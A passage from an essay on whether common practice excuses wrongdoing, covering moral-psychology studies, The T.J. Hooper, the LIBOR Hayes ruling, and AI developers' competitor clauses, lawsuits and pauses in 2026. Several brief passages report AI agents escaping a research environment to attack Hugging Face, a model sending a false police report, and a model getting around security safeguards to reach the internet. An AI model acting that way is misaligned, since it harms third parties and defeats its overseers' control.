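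Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, found a similar effect in six studies with 2,671 participants. When they told participants how common various behaviors were, participants changed their views about whether the behaviors were moral and whether others approved of them. So a company that persuades the public that a practice is widespread may also persuade them that it is acceptable.

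The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviors, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behavior was more common tended to think it more justified. The same person also tended to be more lenient about behaviors they considered common than about ones they considered rare. A survey can't show which belief came first, since someone who cheats on taxes may find it comforting to assume that everybody does. The experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled how common each behavior appeared.

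These findings show how people judge, but not whether they are right to judge that way. Some participants may have been drawing something like Kavka's distinction between offensive and defensive violations. A cleaner test would use a wrongdoer who harms only outsiders and has nothing to fear from competitors. If people still blamed or punished that wrongdoer less because the act was common, their leniency would be hard to defend.

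Courts have good reason to be careful with evidence that everybody does it. People can be wrong about what is common, as the managers in the die-rolling study were. Jurors who make a similar mistake about an industry could excuse a company for following a practice that most of its competitors avoid. In announcing the Lindström study, Karolinska Institutet (2017), the Swedish medical university where some of the researchers worked, also warned that changes in our social environment can quickly alter our moral compass.

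### The tugboats without radios

The best-known American case on this question arose from a gale in March 1928. Two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges north from Virginia when the storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working receiver.

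In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for the loss of barges because its tugs lacked suitable radios. The owner had argued that companies in the business did not generally supply them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that what most people in a trade do is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so important that a company has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other company omits them too. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it would have saved the barges.

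In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. If a radio costs $50 a year and removes a 1-in-500 annual chance of losing a $100,000 barge, it saves an average of $200 a year, so a careful owner would buy it. The calculation doesn't depend on how many other tugs have radios.

Despite its famous language, *Hooper* did not involve a precaution that an entire industry had ignored. Hand observed that there was no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't. The trial judge had gone further and found that radio use on coastal tugs was nearly universal, although many of the sets belonged to the captains. Later courts nevertheless adopted the principle in Hand's opinion.

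American courts today generally treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. The evidence is useful because a common practice shows what companies can afford to do, and a jury should hesitate before deciding that a whole industry is careless. Custom can also count against a company that takes fewer precautions than its competitors. Medicine is the traditional exception, because many courts have let the profession's customs set the standard for doctors.

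If custom set the legal standard everywhere, companies could lower their legal duties by all cutting corners together. Hand's approach prevents this and also reduces the competitive pressure to cut corners. If a tug owner knows that every owner will have to pay for accidents that a radio would have prevented, he has less reason to fear that rivals will save money by doing without one.

Common practice is more likely to reduce punishment than to defeat liability. American courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, against companies that consciously disregarded a danger. A company that took the precautions its industry considered adequate can use that fact to argue that, even if it was careless, it didn't consciously disregard the danger. The argument is much weaker if its own engineers had warned that those precautions weren't enough.

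### Why was only one company prosecuted?

American defendants usually lose when they argue that prosecutors ignored others who did the same thing. Selective prosecution is a recognized but narrow defense. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) that defendants must show that the authorities acted for a discriminatory purpose and didn't prosecute others in a similar position. Prosecutors may not choose whom to prosecute based on race or religion, or to punish someone for exercising a constitutional right, but they may consider their limited resources and favor large or easily proved cases.

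In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court ordered the release of a man who ran a laundry in a wooden building in San Francisco without the required permit. City officials had refused permits to about 200 Chinese owners while letting about 80 others carry on. The owner won because the city had discriminated against Chinese people. Showing that many other wooden laundries were open would not have been enough.

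*Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958) was closer to an ordinary "everybody does it" case. The commission had ordered Moog, which made car parts, to stop illegally charging different customers different prices. Moog said that its competitors did the same and that it would suffer serious losses if it had to stop first. It asked the Supreme Court to delay the order until the commission had dealt with its competitors, not to approve the practice. The Court left that decision to the commission, which was better placed to judge the effect on the industry. The commission could therefore delay the order because of competitors' conduct, but Moog had no right to a delay.

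### What the LIBOR ruling decided

A more recent British case, involving the benchmark interest rate LIBOR, may look like a victory for the "everybody does it" defense. LIBOR determined payments on loans and other contracts around the world. Each day, a panel of banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Tom Hayes, a trader at the Swiss bank UBS, tried to influence the estimates to make his trades more profitable.

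Even a small change in LIBOR could be valuable. With a panel of 16 banks, LIBOR was the average of the middle eight estimates. If one of those eight rose by 0.04 percentage points and stayed in the middle group, LIBOR rose by 0.005 points. A trader with $10 billion in three-month contracts could gain about $125,000, and the other parties to those contracts would lose the same amount.

A jury convicted Hayes of conspiracy to defraud in 2015. The practice had been common and Hayes's managers had known about it, but the trial judge said at sentencing that this was no excuse. The Court of Appeal also rejected the idea that a market can set its own standard of honesty, because everyone in a market may have abandoned ordinary standards. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, Hayes received 14 years in prison, which the Court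 of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over a similar European rate, received four years. After an American court reached a different conclusion in a similar case, a British review commission sent both men's convictions back to the Court of Appeal, which upheld them.

On July 23, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions. As 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains, the trial judges had told the juries that, as a matter of law, an estimate could not be honest or genuine if the bank had been influenced by its trading interests. The Supreme Court held that whether an estimate was honest or genuine was a question of fact for the jury.

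For example, a bank might sincerely have thought that 2.00 and 2.04 percent were equally good estimates, and have chosen 2.04 because a trader preferred it. Under the trial judges' directions, that estimate was automatically dishonest. The Law Gazette reports that the Supreme Court said the directions had confused whether an estimate followed the official definition of LIBOR with whether it was the bank's genuine opinion. An estimate might not follow the definition and still be the bank's genuine opinion. A properly directed jury could have acquitted Hayes, so his conviction was unsafe. LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions* (2025) reports that prosecutors will not seek a retrial.

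The court therefore did not rule that rigging a rate is acceptable when other traders do it. Common practice could still matter at a trial like this as evidence of what a defendant believed. If many banks thought the LIBOR question allowed them to choose any reasonable figure, it is easier to believe that a particular trader honestly thought so too. But showing that other traders' estimates were also false would not help a trader who knew the estimate was false.

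### The November 2026 lawsuits against AI developers

Similar questions may soon come up in California. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

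California sued OpenAI on November 16 under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers the public. The state wants penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI's first public response came close to saying that everybody does it. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes a spokesperson who said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI took the problem seriously and would work with the state on industry-wide safety standards. These were statements to the press, so they don't show what OpenAI will argue in court.

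The claim that other labs face the same challenge has some support. For example, the nonprofits allege that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But labs can face the same challenge and handle it very differently. To show that it followed industry practice, OpenAI would need evidence that other labs tested equally dangerous agents with similar safeguards and monitoring. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that even this might not be enough, though its rule on custom comes from negligence law and may not apply directly to California's claims.

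Industry practice would help OpenAI even less if the state proved that the company broke its own policies. Those policies would suggest that OpenAI already knew what precautions it needed. The state also alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would make it hard for the company to claim that nobody saw the danger.

The nonprofits' suit, filed on November 12, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business as well as OpenAI, so OpenAI can't say it was singled out. The suit asks the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes the complaint's assertion that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable." This looks like an advance answer to the replacement argument. An order against all five would also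 free each of them from competition with the other four, though not with developers outside the case.

The day after the nonprofits sued, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had filed a response. None of the five had yet told the court whether it would defend its conduct by pointing to what the others did.

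## What do AI developers say they will do when rivals weaken safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the five defendants, had partly answered this question before anyone sued them. Each has published a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its most advanced models and the precautions it will take if a model has them. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help a student make a biological weapon until it has built filters that block requests for such help.

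Keeping this promise is harder when a rival releases a similar model without any filters. Some developers have therefore added a competitor clause, which makes their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses are more detailed and work in nearly opposite ways.

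### OpenAI's permission to adjust

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

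The April 2025 update includes an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It first rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
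4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose a rival releases a model that could help a novice make a toxin, and its only safeguard is a filter that experts can bypass in an hour. OpenAI has a similar model with a stronger filter, staff who review suspicious accounts, and identity checks. It might announce that it is dropping the identity checks, arguing that anyone they would stop can already use the rival's model. But it couldn't reduce its safeguards to a filter as weak as the rival's, because it would then be no more protective than the rival.

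The condition about overall risk relies on the replacement argument, and OpenAI makes the assessment itself. The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the rival's. If the rival later removed its filter, OpenAI could meet that condition with weaker safeguards than before, although it would still have to show that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

OpenAI's exception permits changes only after a rival has released something, not when a rival trains a dangerous model in private or only talks about loosening its rules.

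In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules. In the announcement, it said that its separate Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention competitors, so it doesn't settle whether the exception still stands. If OpenAI has ever used the exception as written, it should have said so publicly, because acknowledgment is one of the conditions.

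### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic began with a stricter promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

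After several revisions, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic therefore already had a competitor clause similar to OpenAI's.

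On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). It has made smaller revisions since. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. That version seems to have still been in force in mid-November, when Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August.

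### Why Anthropic rewrote the promise

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the policy's rewrite to a collective action problem, where nobody can get a good result by acting alone. Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from AI, which depends on several developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

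Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore rewrote its promise based on what it expected rivals to do, before any reckless rival had overtaken it. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic now lists its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, separately from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations by itself.

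Anthropic's plans for itself differ most clearly from its recommendations for the industry on AI that could replace the few experts able to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse, identify the most worrying threats and give policymakers ideas for detecting them. The existing protections include filters, access controls for trusted users and rewards for reporting ways around the filters. But it recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm, whether they use the product or steal the model. Anthropic says this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute.

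Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It treats the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety projects, as less binding, describing them as public goals rather than "hard commitments." It says it will grade itself on them publicly and try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

### Three scenarios involving competitors

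Anthropic's competitor clause is now Appendix A of the policy. It lists three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models it concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

The "Anthropic in the lead" scenario applies when the company has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the safety work would take twelve months but a rival catches up after five, this commitment no longer requires Anthropic to finish the work before proceeding.

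The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a close race among careful developers. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay its own models until it can.

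Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to finish a highly capable model. If both rivals can show that their models are safe, Anthropic has to hold back its own model until it can show safety at least as well. If only one rival can, the commitment no longer applies, and Anthropic has no duty under it to match even that rival.

"General upleveling" applies at any level of capability. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard. It does not necessarily have to delay anything in the meantime. For example, if a rival found a cheap way to detect stolen accounts, Anthropic would have to try to do as well, but could keep releasing models meanwhile.

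None of these scenarios describes a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In such a race, Anthropic would still have its company plans and might have to copy a cheap safeguard from someone else, but Appendix A would not require it to delay a model. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. That leaves the decision to Anthropic, whereas the original policy specified what it had to do.

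Anthropic also has to judge whether a scenario applies. It admits that it will often lack the information to know, and says it will use its best judgment. The commitments to delay begin only when Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so a required delay is less likely when Anthropic doesn't know what a secretive rival is doing.

### When Anthropic points to other developers' risks

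A separate part of Anthropic's policy is closer to OpenAI's exception. Anthropic may decide that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry and still go ahead, partly because its systems add relatively little to risks that others would create anyway. It calls this marginal risk analysis.

If Anthropic relies on this reasoning, its regular Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also discuss the benefits of going ahead and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If Anthropic thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, it must say so, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

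Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust was set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, and it helps choose the company's directors. The extra approvals make it harder for one executive to approve a risky model by pointing to a competitor, though the policy sets no level of risk at which the board and the trust must refuse.

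The table compares the clauses. Except for OpenAI's exception, each row comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy.

| Trigger | Permitted or required change | Disclosure | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements | Must publicly acknowledge the adjustment | Stays more protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
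| Anthropic: it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Regular Risk Reports | Its company plans |
| Anthropic: all rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Must match or exceed them, and delay if necessary | Regular Risk Reports | The rivals' overall standard |
| Anthropic: a rival adopts a better safeguard at an affordable cost | Must try to match it, without necessarily delaying | Regular Risk Reports | Its company plans |
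| Anthropic: industry-wide risk is high, but its own share seems small | May proceed if the board and the trust approve | Must compare itself with rivals and report its efforts to get regulation | Its company plans |

OpenAI starts with a requirement and may relax it when a rival behaves badly. Under its appendix, Anthropic starts with no duty to meet its industry-wide recommendations and takes one on when its rivals behave well or fall far behind. In a race against a careless competitor, the results could be similar, because neither company would necessarily have to meet the standard it considers best for the industry. But OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its requirements, while Anthropic might have nothing to announce because it would not be lowering any. If Anthropic had relied on a comparison with rivals, however, its next Risk Report would have to discuss it.

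Anthropic's company plans don't weaken when a competitor's safeguards do, whereas OpenAI's floor can. Anthropic can still change its plans, however. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0, which was a substantial rewrite.

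### Has Anthropic reached its threshold?

Two of Anthropic's three scenarios depend on its threshold for automating AI research. In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company told investors that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner, it amended its SEC filing on November 10 to say that it had based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

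The policy's threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing research or engineering work, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Progress has doubled when developers achieve in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies their effective resources by 9. Because each year's gains multiply the last year's, two normal years would multiply those resources by 81 (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if a single year does that.

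Outsiders have found this hard to check. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. Zinner also points out that the November filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

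Meeting the threshold does not by itself trigger the commitments to delay. The day before the filing, Anthropic said it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The "in the lead" scenario also covers a model that Anthropic will imminently develop, but it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said later that month that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would be hard to reconcile with such evidence. The scenario about careful competitors requires strong evidence about every rival close to building such a model, which a finding about Anthropic's own progress does not provide.

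The threshold triggers the company plans Anthropic made for this stage. They include ambitious research on security and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also plans to test its models' tendencies systematically and improve its internal testing for ways around its safeguards. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the full report and comment publicly. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of its finding.

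### The November 2026 pause

Anthropic slowed down anyway. On November 30, Amodei published an essay in which he proposed legislation and listed steps the company was taking voluntarily. News reports described measures for training a model, using it for research and releasing it.

Anthropic delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security.

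Anthropic will try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it to make future models more capable. This is much shorter than the legal waiting period Amodei proposed, which was perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The pause on releases is separate from the training delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists "pausing model launches" among the voluntary practices that Amodei described. A pause on general release doesn't by itself prevent a company from using a new model internally or offering it to selected customers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier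 Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the training delay does not affect Anthropic's current lineup, so customers keep the models they already have.

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay. The delay shows Anthropic was willing to give up some time in a close race without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

How much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks is disputed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial," given how close American companies are to one another. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it could lose half of that lead in six weeks. One reader replied that Anthropic might have finished training some models and be ready to use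 its computing power on later stages of their development, in which case the delay would set it back much less.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The estimate is low at least partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. He estimated that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These figures come from a model of events that have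 never happened, but they suggest that the training delay may have the smaller effect even though it sounds like the bigger measure.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading earlier that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He expects competitors to copy good practices as well as bad ones. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a recruit, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

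Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports no new delay by OpenAI in response. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

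## Do AI developers' reasons for matching rivals pass these tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want limits that would bind them and their rivals, but both have kept developing more capable models in the meantime.

A developer in this position could be defending either of two choices. It might weaken a safeguard because a rival's is weaker, for instance by removing a filter that blocks questions about toxins. Or it might keep all its safeguards but refuse to stop building more capable models while its rivals continue. The first choice is clearly matching, but the second counts as matching only if building such models is itself harmful or risky. Many of the developers' critics think it is, and the developers come close to saying so in their own warnings.

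### The 2026 dispute over staying in the race

Anthropic gave up its original promise to pause, arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who pressed for the change and had joined the company after it made the promise, added that a company knows too little in advance to choose binding commitments wisely.

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, mostly objected to the broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. He also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy in 2023, replied that he had said only that it drew clear lines, not that the lines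 would never move.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these exchanges and mostly sides with Habryka. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before needing to use it, but he fears that pointing at worse rivals will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever a developer has a lot to lose by stopping.

By October the argument had turned to whether careful people should work at these companies at all. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged the staff who care most about safety to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in AI safety, opposed this kind of advice in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which Alexander uses for the view that careful companies, employees and countries should all stop, even if the race continues without them.

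Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes Alexander's case. Alexander's first choice is for governments to agree on a global pause, but he thinks they probably won't. Much of humanity's chance then depends, he argues, on a fallback he calls Plan C, which goes better if the leading companies take safety seriously. If the careful companies stop, Plan C will depend on companies that are less careful.

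Mowshowitz accepts that the world may need the fallback, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he doubts that reasonable calls to stop would damage the fallback, and he thinks people who quit while raising the alarm do some good. He also says that anyone helping to make something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

### Are rivals really doing it?

All the leading developers are still building more capable models, so a company that declines to pause alone can truthfully say that its competitors haven't paused either. It can also point to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

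A developer that wants to drop a safeguard, such as identity checks, has to show that particular rivals offer equally dangerous models without it. The best public evidence of a general problem comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic (Amodei, 2026). These incidents show that several developers lost control of their systems at times, but they don't show how many had decided to do without a particular safeguard, or which one. Anthropic also rewrote its policy before the reckless race it feared had begun.

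So we can be highly confident that the premise is true of continuing to build. Nobody has yet published the count a developer would need to show that it is also true of weakening safeguards. In his September essay, Amodei proposed a way to get part of that count. Each developer would give outside evaluators, who would check whether it was following its own safety commitments, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic adopted this step without waiting for others. If every developer did, a company that claimed its rivals had dropped a safeguard could ask the evaluators to confirm it.

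### Would holding back ruin a developer?

A developer might argue that safeguards drive customers away. Filters sometimes block harmless questions from biologists, and a business that needs an answer today may switch to a competitor.

Anthropic's record is the best evidence against this. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's decisions that seemed to conflict with its stated concern about safety, and Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that were consistent with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei's list included very strict filtering of biological questions, a delay to the company's Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that by September Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had had two consecutive profitable quarters,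 and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

Anthropic might have earned even more with weaker filters, but earning less is not the same as being ruined. A market leader's claim that strong safeguards would ruin it can be rejected with high confidence. A struggling developer with one product and six months of cash might have a better case, though it would need to show that the safeguards caused its losses.

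Pausing is more dangerous to a company, because customers will eventually want something newer. Suppose a developer that earns $4 billion a month stops training new models but continues to sell its old ones. If it loses 5 percent of its remaining revenue each month, it will earn about $3.4 billion a month after three months and about $1.2 billion a month after two years. It could recover from a three-month pause, but a two-year pause might put it out of business, especially if it had signed contracts for computing power on the assumption that it would keep growing. Calvin lists Anthropic's deals of this kind at $500 billion.

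A developer's contracts for computing power make a pause harder, but the developer chose to sign them. If it expects that it may need to pause, it can ask for contracts that let it delay or resell some of that computing power. If it borrows and buys as though it will never pause, it is partly responsible if pausing would later ruin it.

It's also unclear whose vital interests, in Kavka's terms, would be at stake. Habryka described the senior Anthropic staff who had drafted the safety policy as worth at least tens of millions of dollars each, and often billions. Less senior engineers would find work more easily than most people who lose their jobs. Some office staff and suppliers might suffer more, but it would be hard to call an AI company's failure a threat to most of its people's livelihoods.

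A company also has choices besides carrying on or stopping for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that a company could define for itself. The company would stop some or all of its work on making models more capable, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Irving says Alexander's objections address a cruder version, as Alexander himself admits well into his post.

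With that option available, a leading developer can't use ruin as an excuse for not trying a pause of a few months. It probably could use ruin as an excuse for not pausing indefinitely while every rival continued, if the company's survival is what counts. These conclusions are only moderately certain, because no frontier developer has tried pausing.

### Could developers slow down together?

The hardship also has to be unavoidable. If developers could agree to slow down together, none of them would have to choose between racing and falling behind.

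This seemed unlikely when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz's critique of the rewrite quotes the AI researcher davidad as saying that voluntary slowdowns could no longer plausibly lead to an international agreement capable of containing the danger. It also quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsing that remark. On September 12, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Huamani writes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or chair three of Anthropic's main rivals, all responded favorably that day.

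Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and the plaintiffs say slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Their evidence of coordination includes Amodei's essay and the rivals' public replies to it.

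Amodei had anticipated this in his September essay, which asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for them. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and offer a way to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for its *AI & Antitrust* also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

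Antitrust law is a real obstacle to some agreements, such as a promise among rivals not to release anything before June, but a much smaller one to other things a developer can do. The plaintiffs themselves don't object if a company decides on its own to slow down, lobbies for regulation or asks for an exemption. A developer therefore can't cite antitrust law as its reason for removing a filter, or for opposing a bill that would require filters from everyone. The legality of Irving's conditional pause is less certain. A company that announces it will resume unless its rivals stop is making its own decision, but a plaintiff might call the announcement an invitation to collude.

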